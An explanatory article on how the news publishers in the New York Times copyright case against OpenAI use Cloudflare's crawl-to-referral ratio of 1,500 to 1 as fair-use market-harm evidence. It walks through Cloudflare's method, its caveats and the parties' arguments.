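# The crawl-to-referral ratio as evidence of market harm in the New York Times case against OpenAI

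## The lawsuit, the two uses of news articles, and the fourth fair use factor

The crawl-to-referral ratio compares how often an AI company's automated programs (crawlers, or bots) request pages from websites with how often people visit websites by clicking a link in one of the company's services. The requests are called crawls, and the visits are called referrals. In September 2026 The New York Times and four other news organisations cited a ratio of 1,500 crawls per referral for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a federal court in New York. The number comes from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. It is an average over sites that use Cloudflare, not a measurement of the publishers' own sites.

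The publishers cite the crawl-to-referral ratio in a dispute over fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The ratio might be relevant to the fourth factor of the fair use test, which concerns harm to the market for the original work.

### The parties and the state of the case

The Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build commercial products. There are now four other plaintiffs, according to PPC Land, a trade news site for digital marketing: the Daily News group, whose eight papers include the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post; Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag and IGN and sued in April 2025; the Center for Investigative Reporting, which runs Mother Jones and Reveal; and The Intercept. By OpenAI's count, the news plaintiffs assert rights in more than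 10.8 million works, and their own experts say about 6.3 million of these are in the training data. The Times alone asserts rights in just over six million articles, the oldest from 1928.

Their suits are among a dozen similar cases that the federal courts combined in April 2025 and sent to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The group includes a suit the Authors Guild brought for book writers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence.

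In August 2026 Stein dismissed the news publishers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. The publishers had already given up those claims after the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, according to *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits. The main remaining claim is that the two companies themselves copied the articles. The publishers separately claim that OpenAI removed copyright notices.

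On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each moved for summary judgment. Summary judgment lets a judge decide a claim without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that could change the outcome and the law entitles one side to win. If a reasonable jury could go either way on such a fact, the judge must deny the motion and leave the matter for trial. Stein could deny all three motions or grant part of each. A contested statistic like the ratio might be too weak to win the publishers' motion but still strong enough to defeat OpenAI's.

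Both sides filed their oppositions on 23 October. The publishers' opposition is 76 pages long and covers both defendants, according to PayAuthors, a site that tracks such filings (*News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). OpenAI's opposition to the publishers' motion is 37 pages long, and much of it defends training as a transformative use (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026).

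The US Department of Justice submitted a statement supporting OpenAI's fair use defence the day before the motions were filed. On 6 November, Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and groups who are not parties to the case. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, lists the News/Media Alliance and ProPublica among the publishers' supporters, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association among the defendants'. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side.

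Reply briefs were also due on 6 November under a schedule that Stein approved in March, which set no hearing date, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). The motions were still undecided when Hendrix wrote on 11 November. Two weeks later, the timeline of the case in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* still listed no ruling.

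### Pretraining

The publishers object to two ways that OpenAI uses articles. The older is pretraining, in which OpenAI trains a language model on a very large collection of text before putting it to use. OpenAI describes pretraining most fully in its brief against the book authors, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In its brief of the same name in the news cases, OpenAI says that the same practices apply to news.

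Training a useful model takes hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words. OpenAI took many of these from a filtered version of Common Crawl, an index of billions of web pages that a non-profit of the same name publishes. OpenAI also built datasets from other websites. Both sources contained news articles. The publishers cite a third source, a research archive of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007, which OpenAI obtained under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research and education. OpenAI can get text from Common Crawl or a ready-made archive without sending its own bots to the publisher's site, so a count of its crawls does not capture this collection.

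A raw web page is mostly code, so OpenAI next runs scripts to extract the readable text. The publishers' claim about copyright notices concerns this step. OpenAI then removes duplicates, converts the text into tokens (numbers that stand for words or parts of words), and cuts it into excerpts.

The model has up to trillions of parameters, adjustable numbers that begin at random values. During fitting, the model uses them to assign a probability to each possible next word in an excerpt. In OpenAI's illustration, "drink red wine with" gives 35 per cent for "chicken" and 20 per cent for "beef". An algorithm compares the prediction with the word that actually followed and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. This process repeats millions of times on different excerpts. OpenAI also periodically tests the model on text held back from training, to see whether the patterns it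 has learned apply to new sentences.

OpenAI maintains that the model does not store particular excerpts during training. The publishers reply that ChatGPT can sometimes reproduce passages of their articles, which both sides call regurgitation. Once training ends, the model can write an answer from its parameters without visiting any website. Pages that OpenAI collects only for training therefore don't provide readers with links to click, so one would expect few referrals from them whether or not the copying is legal.

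### Live retrieval

A model that relies only on its training data has no information about anything later. In early 2023 OpenAI began to address this by letting ChatGPT look things up, a function that its lawyers call Browse and the publishers call grounding or retrieval-augmented generation. Here, "live retrieval" means this function.

If a user asks ChatGPT "when does MoMA open today", it rewrites the question as a search query with added context, such as "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026". The query goes to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which returns links and short snippets of text. ChatGPT picks the pages that look relevant and only then requests their content. It takes a limited excerpt from each, combines the information, and writes an answer with links to the sources. According to OpenAI, the user never sees the excerpts, and the model limits how many words from any one source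 can appear in the reply.

In many searches, OpenAI never requests the page from the publisher's site. OpenAI says that more than 96 per cent of the copies the publishers attribute to Browse are only Bing's snippets. Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, had gathered that text earlier. If OpenAI is right, nearly all of the alleged copying in live retrieval would add nothing to its crawl count, even though an answer based on a snippet could satisfy a reader as well as one based on the full page.

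Live retrieval is also the source of referrals, because its answers include links that readers can follow. The two sides disagree on the factual question of whether readers do so.

### OpenAI's three bots

When OpenAI does visit a site, it uses different bots for different jobs. OpenAI describes them in its documentation for developers. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training. OAI-SearchBot gathers pages so that they can appear in ChatGPT's search results. ChatGPT-User visits a page when a person's question calls for it, and does no automatic crawling of the web. (A fourth bot checks pages that advertisers submit and plays no part in the dispute.)

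OpenAI's search and training bots are less separate than their names suggest. A publisher can use robots.txt, a file that tells bots which pages they may request, to admit the search bot and block the training bot. But if a site admits both, OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the publisher can't reliably tell from the bot's name how OpenAI used a page. A ratio that combines the bots also mixes pages taken for training, which lead to no link, with pages fetched for a reader who may be about to click one.

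### What the publishers ask for, and from whom

In their own motion, the publishers seek a ruling that copying took place at five stages and that fair use does not excuse it. PPC Land names four of the stages as acquisition, training, grounding and outputs, and says the fifth is blacked out in the September version of the brief. The fifth appears to be trade in the articles between Microsoft and OpenAI, since PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026), which draws on a later public version, reports the allegation that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of Bing's index between 2019 and 2022. The Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only on works for which the defendants' copy contains at least 80 per cent of the article's three-word sequences and shares a run of 16 words with it. They would leave the rest to a jury.

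The publishers press the acquisition and training claims against both companies. For now, they press the grounding and output claims only against Microsoft, whose chatbot Copilot also answers questions from web pages, because of a dispute with OpenAI over evidence. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had falsely denied for two years that it could search its training data and chat logs for their articles, and that it had deleted or compressed billions of ChatGPT conversations. They want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on a sample of 20 million conversations it produced, and to find that the full logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" grounding on their work and regurgitation of it. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded on 14 August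 that the publishers had mischaracterised events and based their request on routine discovery practices.

If Stein grants the sanctions, the order would establish much of what the publishers would otherwise have to prove, so they have good reason to wait. OpenAI has already moved for a ruling that Browse is fair use or, failing that, that publishers who did not block its bots gave it an implied license to copy. Microsoft seeks judgment on every claim that the Times and the Daily News group have brought against it.

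The ratio describes OpenAI's bots, but the publishers currently seek judgment over live retrieval only against Microsoft. Against OpenAI, they can use the ratio to help oppose the company's fair use defence for training or its motion on Browse.

### The four factors and three kinds of harm

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors for a court to weigh together:

1. The purpose and character of the use: courts ask whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it puts the work to a new purpose.
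2. The nature of the copyrighted work: courts generally allow more copying from factual writing, such as news, than from fiction.
3. The amount used: courts compare the portion taken with the work as a whole and with what the copier's purpose required.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

A fair use factor can favor a copier for one use but not for another, so OpenAI argues all four factors twice in the news cases, once for pretraining and once for Browse.

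The litigation has produced three accounts of how AI might hurt copyright owners under the fourth factor. The most familiar is substitution, where people use the copier's product in place of the original. A reader who asks ChatGPT about a Times investigation and never opens the article seems to be an example, although OpenAI argues that a reader who wanted only the facts does not count, because nobody owns facts. The crawl-to-referral ratio seems most relevant to this kind of harm, since few referrals per crawl could mean that readers are getting what they need without leaving the chatbot. It could also mean that OpenAI's bots request many pages that no user asked about.

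The publishers separately complain that they lost licensing revenue because the defendants used their articles without paying for permission. PPC Land reports that the Times licenses its work to one AI company while suing three others, so a market for such licenses exists in some form. For this complaint, the number of crawls matters more than the number of referrals because it suggests how much material a company wants. It does not show what the company would have paid, or whether the law entitles publishers to payment for this use.

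Market dilution is the newest and most disputed theory. It holds that large numbers of competing machine-written works can harm the market for originals even if none of them copies a sentence. The publishers take it from Judge Vince Chhabria's 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about books. It is unrelated to trademark dilution, a claim that Stein also dismissed in August. In the authors' cases, OpenAI contends that copyright law recognises neither dilution nor lost licensing as a harm. The ratio provides little evidence of dilution because it counts pages requested and visits returned, not readers drawn away from a newspaper by machine-written articles.

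## Where the figure of 1,500 crawls per referral comes from and what it counts

The publishers took the figure from Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's co-founder and chief executive. Much of the traffic evidence in the public version of their September brief is redacted, but PPC Land found one outside statistic printed in full. Citing Prince, the publishers say Google took two pages per visitor in 2015. Their figures for June 2025 are 18 pages per visitor for Google and 1,500 for OpenAI.

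### Prince's remarks

The June 2025 numbers come from an interview that Prince gave on stage in Cannes. Axios hosted the event and reported on the interview on 19 June in *Publishers facing existential threat from AI, Cloudflare CEO says* (2025). Prince said things had become much worse in six months. He said OpenAI had gone from 250 crawled pages per visitor to 1,500 in that time, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince sees trouble ahead for the open web*. He also said that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had gone from 6,000 to about 60,000, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare CEO warns AI crawlers and summaries are eroding the internet's business*.

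On CNBC on 21 May, a month before Cannes, Prince gave the same rise for OpenAI, from roughly 250 to about 1,500, but put Google at 15 to 1, according to PPC Land's explainer on the ratio. Edwards (2025), in *Cloudflare CEO says Google is abusing its monopoly in search*, quotes him at a conference in Lisbon that November giving 1,500 for OpenAI, 40,000 for Anthropic and 20 for Google. His numbers for the other two companies had changed since the spring but OpenAI's had not, so the 1,500 looks like a round number that he repeated from one talk to the next.

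Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks, so the company can see both the bots that request a page and the people who arrive by clicking a link. It handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites.

Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the result, because a publisher alarmed by a high ratio is a likely customer. It sells publishers tools for blocking AI crawlers, and on 1 July 2025, the day it began publishing the crawl-to-referral ratio, it launched a service that lets them charge the crawlers. Belson and Rhea's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, the company post that introduced the ratio, recommends the blocking tools a few paragraphs after the statistics.

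But Prince told the Lisbon audience that 80 per cent of the leading AI companies are also Cloudflare customers. *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays Cloudflare for hints about which pages have changed. These business ties are a reason to check the figure, though they don't make it wrong. Cloudflare has published enough about its method to allow a partial check.

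### The formula

Cloudflare publishes the ratio on Radar, its public website for internet statistics. Belson and Rhea give the calculation:

crawl-to-referral ratio = requests from a platform's bots that receive an HTML page in response ÷ requests for HTML pages whose Referer header names that platform

Cloudflare counts bots' requests for HTML, the format of an ordinary web page, but not their requests for images and scripts. It recognises bots by their user agent, a name that a program sends with each request, and adds together the requests made under all the names that belong to one company. To count referrals, it uses the Referer header, the part of a request that names the site a visitor came from. When someone clicks a link on ChatGPT's website, the browser usually sends ChatGPT's address in that header.

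Suppose OpenAI's bots request 2.7 million pages in one week for training, 200,000 for its search index and 100,000 to answer users' questions. That makes 3 million crawls. If people click through from ChatGPT's website 2,000 times in the same week, the ratio is 3,000,000 divided by 2,000, or 1,500 to 1.

The ratio would be 1,500 with 3 million crawls and 2,000 referrals, or with 30 million crawls and 20,000 referrals, so it doesn't show how many readers ChatGPT sends in total. The ratio can also rise while publishers gain visits. If OpenAI's crawls tripled from 3 million to 9 million the next week and its referrals doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, the ratio would rise to 2,250.

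Cloudflare counts crawls by request, so a bot that fetches one article ten times adds ten to the total. The publishers describe the 1,500 crawls as pages scraped, which makes them sound like 1,500 different pages. In July 2026 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the crawl traffic from bots it considers legitimate goes to pages that have not changed since the bot's last visit. That share covers many companies' bots, but if it also held for OpenAI, fewer than 750 of the 1,500 requests would bring back anything new.

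### Cloudflare's monthly figures for 2025

Prince's number can be compared with a monthly series that the company released two months after Cannes, in Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025). These are the crawls per referral for four of the companies in it:

| 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,217 | 286,930 | 38.5 | 3.8 |
| February | 1,775 | 271,748 | 44.2 | 6.3 |
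| March | 2,217 | 121,613 | 42.3 | 14.6 |
| April | 1,200 | 130,330 | 43.3 | 22.5 |
| May | 996 | 114,313 | 45.1 | 16.7 |
| June | 1,656 | 71,283 | 42.0 | 13.1 |
| July | 1,091 | 38,066 | 40.7 | 5.4 |

OpenAI's ratio for June, the month the publishers name, was somewhat higher than Prince said. Cloudflare puts the average for the seven months at 1,438, so 1,500 is a fair rough figure for the first half of 2025. It is less accurate for May, when Prince first used it, and for July.

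Prince's account of the trend is harder to support. He put OpenAI's ratio at 250 six months before Cannes, in December 2024, but Cloudflare's figure for January is 1,217. Both could be right only if the ratio rose almost fivefold within a few weeks and then increased by 36 per cent between January and June. The two numbers seem more likely to have come from different calculations. PPC Land points out that Cloudflare has never published anything that reconciles Prince's figures with Radar's. The passage of the brief that PPC Land reports does not include the 250 figure, so the publishers' use of the statistic does not depend on a sixfold rise.

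They do rely on Prince for the comparison with Google, which depends heavily on the month chosen. Google's ratio rose from 3.8 in January to 22.5 in April, then fell to 5.4 by July. Dataconomy cites a second set of Cloudflare numbers for Google, with 3.3 in January, 18 in April and 9 in July. Prince's 18 might be the April value from that set. In both sets, Google's ratio was much higher in the spring than a few months before or after, so comparing 2015 with June 2025 exaggerates the lasting increase. Prince is the only source for the 2015 ratio of 2 to 1, since the monthly series begins ten years later.

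On the June figures, OpenAI's bots still made about 126 times as many requests per referral as Google's did. Microsoft, the other defendant, stayed close to 42 requests per referral throughout. That figure doesn't measure the chatbot Copilot alone, because Microsoft uses one crawler for several purposes and Bing's ordinary search results also send people to websites.

Anthropic's ratio fell by 87 per cent in seven months. Cloudflare connects the fall with the addition of web search with clickable sources to Claude, which reached paying users in the United States in March 2025 and everyone by May. If that is right, a company can greatly lower its ratio by giving users links.

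### The choice of week or month

Crawling comes in bursts, so the ratio depends on the period Cloudflare measures. Belson and Rhea report that Google's ratio fell by 19.4 per cent in one week of June 2025, after its main crawler slowed on the 24th. They also noticed several periods that month when GPTBot, OpenAI's training bot, made few or no requests. In the worked example above, a week without GPTBot would remove 2.7 million crawls and cut the ratio from 1,500 to 150, with the same 2,000 readers clicking through.

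Cloudflare's published ratios for OpenAI vary accordingly, even within about five months. The monthly figure for March 2025 is 2,217, but the ratio reached 3,700 at some point that month, according to a Search Engine Journal article on Cloudflare's review of the year. In the first week of August it was 887.

Another article in Search Engine Journal, whose author also sells measurements of how websites appear in AI products, collected seven ratios for Anthropic, ranging from 70,900 to 2,237, that various publications had attributed to Cloudflare within about 13 months. Two of them supposedly described the same month but differed by a factor of roughly 17. Cloudflare had published its method and caveats, and the author blames it less than the writers who repeated the ratios, each of whom dropped some of the conditions attached to them. Something similar has happened to the 1,500 figure, which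 was presented to the court with a month attached but came from an onstage conversation.

### What counts as a crawl

Cloudflare estimates that training accounted for 80 per cent of AI crawling in the year to July 2025, search for 18 per cent and requests on behalf of a user for 2 per cent. Most of the crawls counted in an AI company's ratio therefore probably could not have produced a referral. This matters if the court judges training and live retrieval separately.

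The count of crawls can miss text that OpenAI gets through Common Crawl and Bing. It can also miss crawling under a false name, which Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing in August 2025. PPC Land calls a published ratio an upper bound on the real one because the calculation misses some clicks, but that is only true if the count of crawls is complete.

The ratio may also include requests that websites refused. Many publishers refuse AI bots, and if Cloudflare counts a refused request as a crawl, OpenAI never received some of the 1,500 "scraped" pages. Belson and Rhea's formula requires only that the website respond with HTML. Websites often send refusals, such as "access denied", as HTML pages, so a literal reading would include them. Radar's current definition, in Cloudflare's *AI Insights*, is just as brief, comparing crawl requests for HTML pages with referrals to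 HTML pages. A separate chart there breaks down the response codes that websites send to AI bots, which would distinguish successes from refusals, but Cloudflare does not say whether it applies that distinction to the ratio.

The answer matters less for bots that stay away from an article because of robots.txt. They never request the article, and the robots.txt file they do request is plain text, not HTML. The uncertainty mainly concerns bots that request a page and are then blocked by the website or Cloudflare.

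### Clicks without a Referer header

The best-known weakness in the ratio, which Cloudflare itself disclosed, is that it counts only clicks from the chatbots' websites, not from their apps. Clicks from Claude's native app, the version people install on a phone or computer, carry no Referer header, and Belson and Rhea believe the same is true of other companies' apps. They accept that the ratios may therefore be overstated and write that "it is unclear by how much". Website owners and app makers can also strip the header from links.

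If the share of clicks that Cloudflare counts is known, the true ratio is the published ratio multiplied by that share. If Cloudflare misses half of all clicks from ChatGPT, 3 million crawls produced 4,000 visits instead of 2,000, and the true ratio is 750, not 1,500. If it misses three-quarters, the true ratio is 375.

Missing headers could therefore inflate OpenAI's figure several times over, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap with Google. To bring 1,500 down to the 18 that Prince gave for Google, Cloudflare would have to miss almost 99 per cent of the clicks from ChatGPT. The count for Google is also imperfect. Some people use Google through apps, and Cloudflare excludes referrals from Google's own network because software there can load a page before anyone has decided to read it.

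### OpenAI's ratio in 2026

The figure was 15 months old when the publishers filed their motion in September 2026. AI World's *Internet crawlers should give and take, by now they mostly take* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ratio stayed between 800 and 1,800 up to June 2026. The monthly figure of 2,217 for March 2025 lies outside that range, presumably because the time windows differ. TechnologyChecker's *Search engine market share* (2026), which also draws on Radar, gives ratios for around May 2026 of 857 for OpenAI, 5 for Google and 11,122 for Anthropic. The OpenAI value is a little over half the figure in the brief.

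Prince's figures have meanwhile risen. In a 2026 interview, Masters of Scale's *The internet is breaking. So what’s next?*, he said it was "3,500 times harder" to get traffic from OpenAI than from "the Google of old". Taken literally, that would mean 7,000 crawls per referral for OpenAI if the old Google crawled two pages per visitor. He may have meant 3,500 crawls per referral, which is still about four times the Radar value from around May.

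The newest figures are difficult to compare with the old ones. *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), published by the search optimisation company SEOmator, reports that Anthropic's ratio fell to 484, below OpenAI's for the first time. It also reports that ChatGPT's links have stopped passing a Referer header. If Radar can no longer identify clicks from ChatGPT, OpenAI's ratio will rise even if the number of clicks stays the same.

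Cloudflare now has a second way to count referrals, which might avoid this problem. On 1 July 2026 it opened a dashboard called Attribution Business Insights to its bot management customers. The dashboard gives each customer a ratio for its own site, by AI company, over the past day, week or month. It identifies referrals by UTM parameters, which are labels at the end of a link's address that show where the click came from. These labels can be present even when an app sends no Referer header, but the dashboard doesn't count referrals from links without them. The two methods can give different ratios for the same site in the same week.

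Cloudflare announced the dashboard with a range of 118 to nearly 50,000 crawls per referral. It collected these figures in 2025 (PPC Land, 2026), although some coverage treats them as the dashboard's first results. They match Radar's figures for Perplexity and Anthropic in the first week of August 2025, so the range contains no new measurement of OpenAI.

OpenAI's ratio may soon fall without publishers receiving any more visits. In October 2026 Cloudflare (2026) described a joint project with OpenAI to help OpenAI's crawlers keep up with changes to websites with fewer wasted requests. If OpenAI halved its crawls by no longer fetching unchanged pages, and referrals stayed the same, its ratio would also halve.

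### Whose websites

Radar's headline ratio covers traffic to all of Cloudflare's customers. Cloudflare adds up all the crawls and all the referrals before dividing, so sites that attract many bots and few readers can dominate the result. For example, an archive with 290,000 crawls and 100 referrals would have a ratio of 2,900 to 1, and a newspaper with 10,000 crawls and 100 referrals would have a ratio of 100 to 1. Together they would have 300,000 crawls and 200 referrals, a ratio of 1,500 to 1.

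News sites have much lower ratios than Cloudflare's network as a whole. Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025) gives separate figures for customers in news and publishing for the first week of August 2025. OpenAI's ratio for them was 152 to 1, compared with 887 to 1 for all sites. Anthropic's was 2,500 to 1, compared with nearly 50,000 to 1. ChatGPT-User, the OpenAI bot that fetches pages in response to users' questions, was among the five busiest AI bots on news sites, and Cloudflare suggests that people were asking ChatGPT about current events.

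For a lawsuit brought by news publishers, 152 is a more relevant number than 1,500. It covers only one week, though, and the proportion between the ratio for news sites and the ratio for all sites may not hold all year. If it had held in June, Prince's 1,500 for all sites would have corresponded to about 257 for news. Missing clicks affect the 152 too. If Cloudflare counted only half of the clicks, the true ratio was 76, which would still mean that OpenAI's bots requested dozens of pages from news sites for each visit ChatGPT sent.

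The news figure is still an average over many publications, and a single site's ratio can be far from an average. PatronView, a database for researching charitable donors, found 35,000 crawls per referral in its own logs, counting only Anthropic's search bot.

The 1,500 figure is not a measurement of the plaintiffs' sites. Cloudflare publishes ratios by industry, not by site, so Radar users can't look up The New York Times or the Chicago Tribune, or tell whether either is in the sample. The plaintiffs' sites may also have been unusual by June 2025. According to OpenAI, The Intercept blocked OpenAI's browsing bot in January 2024, and the Times put a hard block on ChatGPT-User that April, so the Times had been refusing that bot for more than a year. ChatGPT could still have shown links to Times articles that it found through Bing, and readers could have clicked them. The Times's ratio for June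 2025 might therefore have been well below the average for news sites, or well above it if Cloudflare counts requests that a site refused.

The date also fits the case poorly. Prince's figure covers crawling in 2025. The Times sued in December 2023, and the latest article it asserts is from 2024. OpenAI had trained the models that prompted the suit long before the crawling Prince measured.

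## The publishers' case: AI companies take the pages and keep the readers

The publishers use Prince's figures in their September brief as part of their evidence on the fourth factor, according to PPC Land. They use the figures to suggest that chatbots have ended an old arrangement in which search engines copied pages and sent readers in return.

The public version of the brief redacts most of the evidence around the figures. It shows that Microsoft recorded lower click-through rates to the plaintiffs' sites from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search, but not how much lower. It also includes a remark by Microsoft's lead counsel that the advantage of a chatbot is that it answers a question instead of returning links to look through. Both items concern Microsoft, and Prince's ratio is the only visible traffic figure about OpenAI that PPC Land found on the publishers' side. It probably remained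 visible because Prince had already given it in public. Stein can read the whole brief, so the ratio may matter less to him than to people following the case from outside.

The number of pages crawled is still redacted in a fuller public version of the brief, dated 16 October. According to PayAuthors, the publishers allege in this version that Microsoft built and ran a crawler for OpenAI under the code name Project Mango and told staff to keep it secret. If Project Mango was still running in 2025 under a name that Cloudflare did not link to OpenAI, its requests are not counted in the 1,500 figure.

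### The broken exchange

The publishers begin their legal argument with substitution, as Jason Kint notes in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* (2026). Kint runs Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers whose members include the Times. He writes that the publishers rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court ruling against a claim of fair use, for the idea that substitution is copyright's "bête noire". According to PayAuthors, the publishers add in their October opposition that training a model on articles and using them to ground a chatbot's answers both serve the articles' original purpose, delivering news to readers.

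Together with the traffic figures, this gives an argument in six steps:

1. A search engine copies web pages to build an index, and it responds to a query with links to those pages.
2. Some people click the links. Publishers show these visitors advertising and sell some of them subscriptions, so they have a reason to let the search engine copy.
3. A chatbot company copies the same pages, but its product writes the answer itself.
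4. People who already have an answer have little reason to open the article, so the chatbot sends few visitors back.
5. With fewer visitors, publishers earn less from advertising and find fewer new subscribers.
6. Publishers can then afford less reporting, so the copying undermines the works it depends on.

Prince's figures mainly support the contrast between search engines and chatbots. He says that for every 1,000 pages scraped, Google sent publishers 500 visitors in 2015 and about 56 in June 2025, while OpenAI sent fewer than one. The ratio of 152 that Cloudflare published for news sites in August 2025 equals six or seven visitors per 1,000 requests by OpenAI's bots. That is about ten times the OpenAI figure in the brief, but far fewer than Prince says Google sent in 2015. None of these numbers comes from the plaintiffs' own sites.

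The publishers object to a company taking pages and giving nothing back, and taking pages for training is the clearest example. It therefore hardly helps OpenAI against this argument that a large share of crawling is for training, even though that may make the comparison with a search engine seem unfair.

The ratio is much weaker support for the claims about money. It doesn't show how many people would have visited a news site if ChatGPT had not answered them, or what their visits would have been worth. The publishers have some more direct evidence about subscriptions. They list tools that outside developers built on OpenAI's platform, with names such as NYTimesGPT, Remove Paywall and Bypass Paywall. Another, Article Reader, summarises a subscribers-only article when a user supplies its address. People who use these tools want a particular article, not just a fact it contains, so the tools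 are good examples of substitution. But their names don't show how many people used them, or how many of them would have paid.

Prince gives much the same history as the publishers. Fortune (2025) reported that on a panel in September 2025 he called the old Google a "great patron" of the internet because it took in pages and linked to them. He also said that AI "answer engines" make it hard for other sites to get traffic. Google replied that its AI search tools create new opportunities for people to discover websites.

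Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, made a similar argument in a suit against Google. Penske said that Google's AI summaries kept users from clicking through, which hurt its revenue from advertising, subscriptions and affiliate links (which earn a publisher commissions on sales), according to the trade publication Digiday. It told the judge that Google had shattered a "longstanding bargain" on which the open internet depends, according to MLex's *Publishers defend US antitrust claims over Google’s generative AI products*. The judge dismissed the suit in September 2026, along with one from the education company Chegg. He had dismissed a third, from two newspaper publishers, in March. Singh (2026) argues in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* that the judge rejected only the particular theories these companies presented.

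Those were antitrust suits, about whether Google had broken competition law. In a copyright suit, the publishers don't have to prove that a bargain existed. They say that OpenAI copied their articles without permission and must justify the copying. The old exchange helps them explain why they tolerated copying by search engines but object to it here.

The ratio could also help the publishers against OpenAI's claim that those who didn't block its browsing bot gave it an implied licence. If publishers left their sites open because search engines sent them readers, that is poor evidence that they agreed to copying that sends them almost no readers. The publishers themselves reply more directly that copyright is not an "opt out" system, and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

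### The reply to growth at the Times

OpenAI points out that the Times has gained revenue and traffic since ChatGPT appeared. The publishers consider this legally irrelevant, PPC Land reports, partly because they say the defendants must prove there was no harm. Kint, whose wording is his own and not the brief's, calls company-wide traffic growth "the antithesis of the use-specific analysis" that fair use requires, because the defendants have to justify each use of each work. He adds that a publisher can use OpenAI's models in its own business and still be harmed by the copying that helped build them.

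The logic is sound, though limited. If a newspaper grows from 100 million visits one year to 105 million the next, but would have had 110 million without chatbots, it has still lost 5 million visits. A total can also hide a loss in one part of the business. The Times sells puzzles and recipes as well as news, so it could gain subscribers overall while fewer people read its reporting.

Growth at the Times also doesn't show how the other plaintiffs are doing. On 5 August 2026 the Times reported that its digital advertising revenue had risen 20.7 per cent, to $114 million for the quarter. A day later Ziff Davis, another plaintiff, wrote $54.8 million off the value of its health media business after advertising revenue fell. Advertising can fall for many reasons besides ChatGPT, so the write-down doesn't prove harm from AI.

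However, the publishers' reply also weakens their own use of the ratio. If one company's revenue is too broad a measure to show how a particular use affected particular articles, then an average across all of Cloudflare's customers and all of OpenAI's bots is even broader. The publishers could answer that they are only rebutting a defence, and need less evidence than the side that has to prove it. That might be enough to defeat OpenAI's motion, but the ratio would still not measure harm to any of the 10.8 million works in the case.

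### Why each AI company would rather not pay

Kint credits the plaintiffs with the broader point that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each participant does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but when all of them do so they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Every AI company benefits if reliable journalism survives, but each would rather take it for free and leave the others to pay for it.

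Suppose there are ten AI companies, and every $10 million paid to publishers supports reporting worth $3 million to each of them. A company that alone pays $10 million gets back $3 million. If all ten pay, each gets $30 million of value for its $10 million, a gain of $20 million. But a company that holds out while the other nine pay gets $27 million of value for nothing. Each company therefore does best by not paying, and if they all reason this way, the reporting never happens.

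Search engines largely avoided this problem because their service was sending people to other websites. Google sent readers to newspapers whether or not it cared about the newspapers' future. A chatbot can satisfy its users without sending them to another site, so its developer has to choose to support publishers, through prominent links or payment. The publishers want copyright law to stop AI companies from copying their work for free.

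Some AI companies do pay publishers, contrary to the simple version of the dilemma. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) discloses that OpenAI has a licensing and technology agreement with Axios. Companies might sign such deals because they fear lawsuits or want material that a crawler cannot reach, but the deals show that the incentive to refuse to pay is not overwhelming.

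The argument is also in some tension with another of the publishers' claims. In their October opposition, they stress that the defendants' own experts admit the models didn't need news articles to generalise (to handle text they had not seen in training), and they argue that the copying therefore had no justification. But if models can do without the articles, an AI company that had to pay for them might leave them out, and publishers would gain little from winning. The tension is weaker for live retrieval, since a chatbot can't report yesterday's events unless somebody has first found out what happened.

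### Machine-written news sites

The publishers also say that AI is filling the market with cheap imitations of their work. They call these "pink slime", meaning low-quality material plagiarised or remixed from real reporting and presented as local journalism. They calculate from OpenAI's published prices that a customer could generate one million 500-word news-style articles, without an author, editor or reporter, for roughly $6,800, or about two-thirds of a cent each. The Times's chief executive said in August 2026 that the company spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or around $4,000 each.

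Their example is Prism News, which they describe as having four employees and 200 AI-generated publications that pose as local newsrooms and hobby sites. Integral Ad Science, which checks where advertisements appear, has separately cited machine-written sites that publish up to 1,200 articles a day.

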